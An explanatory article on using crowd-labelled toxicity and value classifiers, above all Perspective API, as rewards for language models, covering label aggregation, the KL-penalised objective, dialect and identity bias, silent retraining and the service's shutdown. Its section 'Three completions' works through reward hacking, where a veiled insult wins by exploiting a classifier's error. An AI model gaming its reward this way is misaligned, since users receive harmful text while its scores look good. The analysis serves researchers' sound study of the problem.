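# Toxicity and value classifiers trained on crowdworker labels as rewards for language models

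## How a classifier built on crowd labels becomes a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Models trained on web text learn to reproduce its insults and threats. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to train out this behavior using a second, usually smaller model called a classifier. Crowdworkers, who are paid per small task and usually hired through an online platform, label a large number of texts, and the classifier learns to predict their labels. Its score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the language model writes text, receives a score and is adjusted to make that score as high as possible.

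A toxicity classifier scores how likely people are to call a text rude, insulting, threatening or hateful. A value classifier predicts whether people would judge a text or a described action to be morally or socially acceptable. Either can serve as a reward, but the language model may then raise its score without writing anything better. If the classifier is biased against a group, a dialect or a topic, training can also pass that bias on to the language model.

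### From ten opinions to one label

For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowdworkers label Wikipedia comments for personal attacks. The researchers started from 63 million comments on discussion pages. Only about 1% of a random sample were attacks, too few for a classifier to learn from, so they added comments that users had made around the time moderators blocked them for attacking others. About 17% of those were attacks. At least ten crowdworkers then judged each of the resulting 115,737 comments. The workers first had to pass a ten-question test, and more test questions were mixed in with the real ones. They still disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.45.

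Developers must combine ten workers' judgments of a comment into one training label. If seven of the ten call it an attack, a majority rule labels it an attack, while a fraction rule labels it 0.7. A classifier trained on majority votes estimates the probability that most workers would call a comment an attack, while one trained on fractions estimates how many of them would. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both, and fractions worked better even for predicting the majority's verdict. Their best classifier ranked a random attack above a random harmless comment 96.6% of the time when trained on fractions and 95.9% when trained on majority votes.

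Majority voting is a common way to settle disagreements between labellers. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets and found that 48 use a simple majority and 9 discard the disputed texts. More than half do not report who the labellers were.

Classifiers do badly on texts that crowdworkers disagree about. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used about 20,000 posts that three crowdworkers had each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. A classifier trained on the majority labels was right 69% of the time overall, but 80% where all three workers agreed and 58% where they did not. Training on the fraction of workers who chose each label left that gap as wide as before. This seems at odds with the Wikipedia result, but it may be because three labels give a much coarser fraction than ten. The disagreement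 does not seem to come from carelessness, since workers who chose different labels had often highlighted largely the same words as their reasons.

A majority vote can also give two similar sentences opposite labels, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) illustrates, and it tends to discard the views of groups that are a minority among the labellers. This is one source of classifier bias, which is systematic error against certain groups, dialects or topics, such as scoring a harmless mention of a minority as toxic.

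### From the label to the reward

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a toxicity classifier on crowd labels and used it as a reward for a language model. They started with 1.8 million online comments that Google's Jigsaw unit had published in 2019, each with the fraction of raters who found it toxic. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half its raters said so, and as harmless only if none did. They excluded the roughly 396,000 comments in between from this main task.

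They used the rest to train a classifier built from BERT, a pretrained text-reading model. They also trained the classifier to recognise which identities a comment mentions, hoping to reduce bias. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, then wrote continuations of up to 20 tokens. Its prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from web text. A harmless continuation received a positive reward and a toxic one a negative reward.

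People could give those rewards themselves, but training requires too many of them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 generate two million continuations in a training run for which they had collected as few as 5,000 human judgements. Ten judgements per continuation would have meant collecting 20 million, and training would have had to pause until people had judged each batch.

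A classifier can substitute reasonably well for crowdworkers on text like its training data. Wulczyn and colleagues split the crowdworkers who had judged the same comments into two groups and measured how well one group's average predicted the other's verdict. Their classifier predicted the verdict better than a group of three crowdworkers did. That result holds for Wikipedia comments, though, which are the kind of text the classifier was trained on.

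The reward models behind chat assistants usually come from comparisons instead. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. They fitted a model whose scores obey

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If a preference model gives text A a score of 2 and text B a score of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a labeller prefers A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. A classifier's score, by contrast, can be interpreted for a single text.

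Someone who compares two answers can weigh accuracy, usefulness and tone together, but a toxicity label records only whether a text offends, so an empty or evasive answer can get the top score. The contractors also compared text written by language models, while crowd labels are mostly for comments that people posted online.

Ziegler and colleagues compared two rewards for training GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. One was fitted to 5,000 human comparisons, and the other was the score of a classifier fitted to Amazon reviews. Human raters preferred the version trained on the comparisons 77% of the time. Some of that margin may be due to the differences between product reviews and novels. The raters also came from the same labelling company as the people who made the comparisons, which the researchers themselves call perilous.

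### The objective and its optimum

The language model being trained is called the policy, π, and π₀ is the model before this training. For a given prompt, π(y) is the probability that the policy produces completion y, and r(y) is the reward for that completion. If training maximised only the average reward, the best policy would produce the highest-scoring completion every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a flawless reward, because such an objective has no term for variety.

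The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy moves away from the original model. Training then maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

with both sums running over all possible completions. The left-hand sum is the expected reward. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the original model, which is zero when the two agree. The number β sets the price of moving away. In practice each sampled completion receives r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), so a text that the policy has made ten times as likely as it used to be pays 2.3β. In the usual arrangement, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score arrives at the end of the completion and the penalty is spread over its tokens.

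This objective has an exact solution, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives in a few lines. Take the derivative with respect to each π(y), under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, and set it to zero:

r(y) − β( log π(y) − log π₀(y) + 1 ) + λ = 0,

where λ is the multiplier that enforces the condition. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

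A text that the original model could never produce has zero probability under this formula, however high its score. The formula divides each score by β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. As β approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring text that the original model could produce.

Choosing β is therefore a compromise. A high value keeps the policy fluent but also close to the original model, including its faults. If the value is low, the policy can exploit errors in the reward, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes set a target for the divergence and adjusted β during training to meet it, and Faal and colleagues did the same.

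The formula gives the optimal policy, but nobody can compute Z, which sums over every possible text. Training instead approaches the optimum in small steps, very often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The current policy generates a batch of completions, and each receives a reward. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected reward, and the actual reward minus this estimate is called the advantage. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It trains on the same batch several times, which could change the policy too much, so it takes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from moving that ratio outside a band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot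 tasks, this clipping gave a normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 with no limit. Clipping restrains each step relative to the previous policy, but many small steps can still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the original model.

### Three completions

Suppose a prompt has only three possible completions: a rude remark, a polite remark and a politely worded insult. The original model writes them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. A classifier scores their harmlessness as 0.40, 0.80 and 0.99, in the same order. The first two scores are right, but the insult deserves 0.10. The formula for the optimum then gives the following.

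| | Rude remark | Polite remark | Veiled insult | Average classifier score | Average deserved score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| β = 1 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 1.6% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| β = 0.1 | 3.5% | 78.4% | 18.1% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.03% | 39.3% | 60.6% | 0.92 | 0.38 |

At β = 1 the policy barely changes, and the veiled insult has a probability of about 2%. At β = 0.1 that rises to about 18%, but the rude remark has nearly disappeared and the output is better overall. At β = 0.05 the veiled insult reaches about 61%. The classifier's average score is then the highest in the table, but the text is worse than before training.

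Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, means raising the classifier's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher score still corresponds to better text. Later experiments have observed it in real models.

The jump follows from a formula that *GARDO* (2025) uses to explain reward hacking in image generators. At the optimum, the ratio between two completions' probabilities equals their original ratio times exp(score difference / β). The polite remark starts out 29 times as likely as the veiled insult but scores 0.19 lower. At β = 0.05, that difference multiplies the insult's relative chances by about 45, which makes it more likely than the polite remark.

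This classifier is right 99% of the time on the original model's output, but that accuracy is a poor measure of how well it will work as a reward. Accuracy weights each error by how often the original model produces the text. Training multiplies that frequency by exp(r/β), so a rare text with a mistakenly high score can come to dominate the trained model's output.

The direction of an error matters more than its frequency. A second classifier might wrongly score the polite remark 0.50 but correctly score the veiled insult 0.10. It would score 29% of the original output incorrectly, yet at β = 0.05 the insult would appear less than once in 100,000 completions.

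The classifier's bias reaches the language model when the classifier scores harmless text too low. If two harmless sentences are equally likely before training, and the one that mentions a minority scores 0.70 while the other scores 0.90, then training with β = 0.1 makes the first more than seven times less likely than the second.

The form of the score also matters. Ziegler and colleagues used their review classifier's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), rather than the probability p. Log-odds stretch the top of the scale, so 0.80 and 0.99 end up far apart. With log-odds as the reward, the veiled insult would get about 38% already at β = 1. Readers therefore need to know the scale of the reward as well as β to judge how tightly a training run was constrained.

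Real training may not reach the optimum, because PPO learns only from completions the policy writes. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) show this for undesirable outputs in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They rewarded a small model with a toxicity classifier's score and let it complete the words "This man is a". Standard methods, including PPO, quickly cut the probability of swear words but then stalled, because the model wrote too few of them to learn from. By the same logic, an exploit the policy never writes does no harm, but PPO will find one that appears once in a hundred samples over a run of two million.

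Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, observe that when the metric is an imperfect neural network, it is easy to find nonsense that scores well. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without the KL penalty, the model easily reached high scores, but its writing also showed a sign of becoming less natural. Its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, rose.

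### Other uses of the same labels

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to use a toxicity classifier. Developers can also use it to filter the worst texts out of the training data before training the language model. Or they can leave the model unchanged and sample outputs until one scores well enough. Korbak and colleagues treat this last method as another way to reach the same kind of target distribution as reinforcement learning, with the extra computation needed every time the model is used instead of in a single round of training.

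A further group of methods steers the choice of words during generation and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Faal and colleagues describe three:

- PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) attaches a small classifier to the language model's internal activations and, as the model writes, shifts those activations in the direction that improves the classifier's verdict.
- GeDi (Generative Discriminator) uses a second language model that can write in either a toxic or a non-toxic mode. Bayes' rule turns the two modes' probabilities into a toxicity estimate for every possible next token.
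- DExperts combines the original model with an "expert" and an "anti-expert" language model, so that a token becomes likely only if the expert favours it and the anti-expert does not.

GeDi and DExperts thus replace the classifier with language models, but they too depend on somebody having sorted texts into toxic and harmless.

Faal and colleagues compared their reinforcement-learning method with PPLM and DExperts on 2,000 toxic prompts. They measured expected maximum toxicity, the highest toxicity score among 20 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Their method lowered it from 0.64 to 0.17, further than either alternative did. The scores came from Perspective API, Google's public toxicity classifier. This was a separate model from the reward, but the two were not fully independent, because the comments used to train the reward also came from Google.

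## Perspective API and the labels behind it

Perspective API is an online service that takes a text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Google's Jigsaw unit launched it in 2017 to help publishers and platforms find abusive comments. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it was processing 500 million requests a day by 2021. Researchers adopted it because it was free, responded in a tenth of a second and came from a well-known institution. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, 61 used it to score language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques.

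Some researchers have also used Perspective API's score directly as a reward, and many more have used it to check whether training with another reward worked. Errors in the score can therefore affect both what a model learns and how its training is evaluated.

### From Wikipedia to news comments

Perspective grew out of the Wikipedia study described earlier, in which Wulczyn and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether a comment contained "a personal attack or harassment", not whether it was toxic. Workers could mark the attack as aimed at the recipient, aimed at someone else, quoted from another person or of some other kind. The researchers had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This makes the labels more reliable, but the question people answer most consistently may not be the one that best captures abuse. The researchers say they know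 little about the 4,053 crowdworkers and warn that these workers may have a different idea of a personal attack than Wikipedia's own editors.

Jigsaw then collected labels for toxicity itself. Its *Research* page lists about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that some 5,000 crowdworkers rated for toxicity, and a much larger set from Civil Comments. Civil Comments ran comment sections for news sites and made the comments public when it closed in 2017. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reports that the Civil Comments set dates from 2015 to 2017 and comes from independent English-language sites.

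Jigsaw had crowdworkers label about 1.8 million of these comments. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten people saw each comment with the instruction "Rate the toxicity of the comment", though more than 100 people saw some comments. The published label is the fraction who found the comment toxic. Faal and colleagues trained their reward model on this dataset.

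A classifier that predicts such fractions estimates what share of people would object to a text, not how strongly they would object. If all ten crowdworkers find a comment slightly rude, its label is 1.0. A veiled threat that only six of them recognise gets 0.6. A language model rewarded for low scores would then earn less reward for the rude remark than for the threat.

Perspective's public score is also not quite the predicted fraction. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless. If the score is an accurate probability for such a collection, a comment that scores 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being toxic. But only about 8% of the Civil Comments data counts as toxic. At that rate, the odds are multiplied by 8/92, which gives about 0.78 to 1, or a 44% probability of being toxic. A comment that scores 0.5 has an 8%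 probability.

This rescaling does not change which of two texts scores higher, but it affects any study that uses a fixed toxicity threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.7. If the reward is in log-odds, assuming a different share of toxic text adds the same constant to every score, which does not change the optimal policy. If the reward is the probability itself, the differences between scores change, and so does the optimal policy.

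Perspective was also trained on data beyond the two public datasets. Hartmann and colleagues cite a figure of 38 million training records for the multilingual version that Jigsaw described in 2022. Jigsaw has not documented where all of these records came from or who labelled them.

### Two conditions or one

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A comment has to meet both conditions. Hartmann and colleagues compared this definition with Jigsaw's partly published labelling scheme and found that the scheme required only one of them. Crowdworkers could label a rude comment toxic even if they thought nobody would leave over it, or one that was not rude if they thought it might drive people away.

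For example, the labelling scheme lets a crowdworker who considers swearing rude label a friendly remark toxic because it contains a swear word, even though the remark is harmless under the public definition because it is unlikely to make anyone leave the discussion. A researcher who relies on that definition will therefore think the classifier measures something narrower than it does. It is hard to say how many labels this affected without the full instructions and the individual answers.

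Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxicity generally drives people away. They cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. This suggests that the effect of toxicity depends on the reader, which a single score per text cannot represent. It does not refute the definition, because people can spend longer on a platform and still leave a particular discussion, and the targets of abuse may leave while onlookers stay.

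Perspective also scores each text without the conversation around it. In a 2020 study by Jigsaw and the Athens University of Economics and Business, seeing the previous comment changed a significant share of people's judgments, but giving classifiers the same context did not make them more accurate.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and the documentation did not mention this. That is enough for a short continuation of a web sentence, but an insult near the end of a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs would not have affected the score.

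### Harmless sentences about minorities

Jigsaw's own researchers were among the first to show that its classifiers were biased. Dixon, Li and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, 2017) reported that early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the problem to the training data of 127,820 Wikipedia comments, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

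Those figures show why a classifier would make this mistake. About 9.6% of comments in the accompanying test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a comment containing "gay" was toxic:

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

More than half of the comments with this word were toxic, compared with about one in ten overall. A classifier can therefore reduce its training error by treating the word itself as evidence of toxicity, especially if it has seen the word in few harmless comments. An unrepresentative set of comments can produce this bias even if the crowdworkers labelled every comment correctly.

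To measure this bias, the researchers put 51 identity terms into sentence templates, producing 77,000 test sentences, half toxic and half harmless. An unbiased classifier would have similar error rates for every term. They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly, chosen to correct the balance of toxic and harmless examples among both short and long texts. The differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate summed to 74.13 before the change and 52.94 after it, a fall of 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages instead raised the total slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement did not come from having more data. The classifier ranked ordinary comments about as well as before.

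This correction added less than 4% to the training data, but most of the measured bias remained. It also required the researchers to know in advance which words to look for. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), a later Jigsaw paper, points out that templates are a limited test too, since people rarely write such tidy sentences. It also describes how crowdworkers marked which identities were mentioned in 450,000 of the Civil Comments. Jigsaw published those labels and ran an open competition to build less biased classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues call such openness about a failure rare among commercial providers.

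Dixon and colleagues also invented an example to show how a standard accuracy test can hide this kind of bias. Their imaginary classifier gives higher toxicity scores to all comments containing the word "short". Among comments with the word, and among comments without it, the classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one 93% of the time. When the two groups are mixed, the figure falls to 79%, because some harmless comments about short people outrank toxic comments about others. A language model trained against this classifier could raise its reward by never mentioning short people.

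### African-American English

A classifier can also be biased against a dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African-American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. They used two sets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. A separate program estimated from each tweet's words how likely the tweet was to be in African-American English. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first set and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

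The researchers then trained a classifier on each set. The first labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9% of the inoffensive tweets in English associated with white speakers. For the second classifier and the label "abusive", the figures were 26% and 4.5%. These errors are measured against the crowdworkers' own labels, so the classifiers flagged tweets that even the possibly biased crowdworkers had accepted.

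On a different collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave tweets in the dialect an average probability of 39% of being "offensive", compared with 19% for tweets in white-associated English. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison assumes neither group's tweets are really more offensive on average. The difference was smaller, with averages of 20% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors, when they used the race that Twitter users had reported in a survey instead of estimating it from their words.

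To test whether crowdworkers would do better if they knew more about a tweet, the researchers selected 1,351 tweets and hired separate groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. Each group gave five judgments per tweet. For tweets in African-American English, the shares of "yes" answers were as follows:

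| What the crowdworkers saw | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how often people thought a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly reduced how often they found it offensive themselves.

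The instructions for the second and third groups also explained, with examples, that certain words are harmless in African-American English. Some of the effect may come from that explanation rather than the extra information, or, as the researchers mention, from a wish not to appear prejudiced. About three quarters of the crowdworkers were white, and no panel of dialect speakers established which answers were right. Still, the experiment shows that a label depends partly on what the labeller knows about the speaker, and crowdworkers who label isolated comments know almost nothing about who wrote them.

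Sap and colleagues tested Perspective itself in December 2018. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity of 6%, but gave 95% to the same sentence with "his ass" in place of "him", a harmless expression in African-American English. Perspective's scores correlated with use of the dialect at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled sets, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets. One plausible reason is that the builders of the labelled sets searched for tweets likely to be offensive, which contain more of the words that the dialect shares with insults. The bias may therefore be slight in everyday text but severe in text with such words, which detoxification experiments concentrate on.

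Later studies found similar problems across languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite one in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and its English equivalent at 0.97, and another in which it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

### The people who give the labels

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined what crowdworkers believed, rather than changing what they knew as the dialect experiment had. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts: five prejudiced against Black people, five in African-American English and five merely vulgar. Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including those on a standard psychological scale that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

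People who scored higher on this scale found the anti-Black posts less racist (correlation −0.57). Those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm found them more racist (correlation 0.53). Conservatives rated these posts as less racist than liberals did, but people with more traditional values found vulgar posts more offensive.

Beliefs made much less difference to ratings of African-American English. The correlation between the racial-attitudes scale and finding these posts racist was only 0.09. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, white and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. Hiring more Black crowdworkers might therefore not remove the dialect bias, although five posts are too few to be sure.

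In a second study, which more closely resembled ordinary labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The links between attitudes and ratings of anti-Black posts were weaker but in the same direction. In this study, conservatives did rate posts in African-American English as more offensive and more racist.

Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores on these 571 posts with the ratings of different groups. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high on the racial-attitudes scale and at 0.17 with those of people low on it. These results are thin evidence for the claim they have led to, that Perspective rates racism as prejudiced people do. Both correlations are low, the difference between them narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call the analysis a pilot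 study.

Larger surveys support the general point that people with different experiences judge toxicity differently. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

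Jigsaw has not published who Perspective's crowdworkers were or all of their labelling instructions. As Hartmann and colleagues argue, outsiders can measure that the classifier penalises a dialect but cannot tell whether the cause is the workers, their instructions or the choice of comments.

### Is disagreement noise?

Averaging the answers of several crowdworkers evidently cancels out much of the variation between them, though it would be a full remedy only if their disagreement were all noise. In the comparison of crowdworker groups by Wulczyn and colleagues, a single worker's answers ranked an attack above a harmless comment 88.5% of the time, while the average of ten workers did so 98.5% of the time.

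But the average converges on the opinion of the people in the pool. If people who have been harassed are a small part of it, they will still be a small part after hiring a hundred more workers from the same source. Ratings of anti-Black posts also vary with raters' politics and attitudes towards race, which random mistakes would not do, so at least some of the disagreement reflects real differences in what people object to.

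Training on fractions preserves part of this information but doesn't record who objected. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a Google and Jigsaw study, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues recruited separate pools of crowdworkers who described themselves as African American or as LGBTQ, and compared their labels with those of other raters. According to Jigsaw's summary, raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled comments about identity. The researchers also compared classifiers they had trained on the different pools' labels.

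In jury learning, a model learns to predict how each individual labeller would answer, and the developer then chooses a "jury" whose predicted answers determine the score. Suppose 80% of one group finds a comment toxic but only 20% of everyone else does, and the group makes up a tenth of the labellers. The usual score, the fraction of all labellers who call the comment toxic, is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and a majority vote would most likely class the comment as harmless. With the same labels, a jury drawn half from the group gives 0.50, and a jury drawn entirely from the group gives 0.80.

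This makes the choice visible but does not settle it. People hostile to a minority also share a consistent point of view, but few developers would want to give them more weight on comments about that minority. Members of a group can also disagree with each other. And training a language model requires one number for each text, so somebody has to decide how much each view counts. If the labels are simply averaged, whoever recruits the crowdworkers makes that decision, often without noticing.

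### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time to keep up with changes in language and correct the classifier's faults. It did not announce every update, and users could not go back to an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured how these updates had affected published results.

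The researchers began with RealToxicityPrompts, whose creators had scored every text with Perspective before September 2020, and scored the same texts again in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, while 232 newly counted as toxic. The researchers report a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, though their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The most toxic category shrank even more. Of the 25,000 full sentences chosen for the dataset because they scored at least 0.75, only 5,228 still did.

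Many of the changes look like corrections. In 2020 Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.87 to a sentence saying that Semen Padang is an Indonesian football club, and in 2023 it gave 0.01. The score for the beginning of a definition of arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The new version also scored some vulgar compound words above 0.7 that the old version had missed. The later classifier was probably better, but its scores were not comparable with the earlier ones.

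This made comparisons between language models less reliable. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University, had scored 37 models with Perspective as it added them over about six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved outputs in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, even though its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, because many models had similar scores. The models with the least toxic output mostly kept their places.

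The same problem can make a new method look better than it is. Researchers often copy the results of older methods from earlier papers and score only their own outputs. UDDIA, a detoxification method published a few months before the study, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but rescoring the same text gave 23.6%. Researchers who scored a new method with the new version of the API and copied the old figure for UDDIA could have reported an improvement of almost ten percentage points even if the new method's text was just as toxic.

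Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and rescore all outputs together whenever they compare methods. This makes the scores comparable, but they can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that overestimates the toxicity of text in a particular dialect will do so for every method in the comparison.

### When the same classifier trains and grades

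Hartmann and colleagues see a larger problem in Perspective's many roles, which they call circular evaluation. Developers used it to remove toxic text from training data, researchers used its scores as training labels for other classifiers, and benchmark designers then used it to grade the results. If Perspective wrongly scores a harmless expression as toxic, a filter based on it removes that expression from the training data. The resulting model seldom writes the expression, so the mistake improves the model's Perspective score, and nothing in the procedure can reveal the mistake.

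The evaluation is even more circular when the Perspective score is also the reward, because a low score at the end then shows only that training lowered the score. Showing that the text is less toxic requires an independent evaluation by people or models that had no part in the reward. Even that may not be enough if the evaluators look only for toxicity, since they would find nothing wrong with a model that has stopped writing in a dialect. Someone has to check separately for kinds of writing the model no longer produces.

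Using a different classifier helps only if it makes different errors from Perspective, and one trained on the Civil Comments labels can make the same errors.

The argument for circularity is logically strong, but there is less evidence about the size of the effect. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed how papers used Perspective. They did not measure how much error each round of filtering and grading adds, and they leave that to future research.

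### The end of the service

Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the decision to the progress of AI, lower demand for a separate toxicity service and its own wish to work on new problems.

From then on, nobody will be able to rescore old and new outputs together, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommended, or repeat a training run that used Perspective's live score as a reward. To preserve something for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues collected 77 datasets, including Civil Comments and RealToxicityPrompts, and had Perspective score them between May and August 2026. They obtained scores for 5,897,618 texts, about 96% of the total. The archive holds six scores per text, including toxicity, insult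 and threat, and the date of each query, but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets.

Researchers can use the archive to compare a replacement with the last version of Perspective on those texts. They cannot use it to judge the output of a new language model, because it has no scores for new text. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language and the instructions given to labellers, which would remove much of this limitation.

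They also checked the alternatives against ten requirements for a successor, including fixed versions, a clear statement of what the tool measures, and independence from the systems it evaluates. None of the available classifiers had both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures.

- Detoxify is an open classifier trained on the data from Jigsaw's three competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and its makers warn that it tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the intention.
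- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. The company can change the model behind it at any time, as Jigsaw could with Perspective.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models with downloadable weights that judge a text against a written policy. Users can state exactly what they want to forbid, but two studies with differently worded policies measure different things.

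Anyone can keep a copy of a downloadable model, so a study that publishes the model's exact version and policy text can be repeated years later. This solves the problem of silent retraining but not the problem of biased labels. Hartmann and colleagues recommend such open models for new projects, with human labels wherever possible. They also caution against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published much of its data and several studies of its own errors, which gave critics far more to examine than other companies have.

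## Teaching GPT-2 social norms with a classifier first trained on a children's comic

In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 to write less about non-normative behaviour, their term for behaviour that violates social norms. They used a value classifier to catch sentences that describe such behaviour in inoffensive language. For example, a sentence about a man who forges a friend's signature to escape his debts contains no rude words, so a toxicity classifier would probably let it pass, though most people would condemn what he does. Unlike PPLM, this method changes the language model's parameters.

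The classifier came from earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained it on *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. In each strip, two boys face the same everyday situation, and Goofus behaves badly while Gallant behaves well.

### Who supplied the labels

Frazier and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from Goofus and Gallant strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They labelled every sentence about Gallant normative and every sentence about Goofus non-normative, so the first labels came from the cartoonists and required no crowdworkers. They left out older strips because manners have changed since the comic began in the 1940s.

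They then trained BERT on half of the sentences and tested it on the other half, where it labeled 90.8% correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task got 81.8%. The correct label depended only on which boy the cartoonists had drawn, and BERT had seen about 700 examples of how they write about each, so its higher score doesn't make it a better judge of manners than people.

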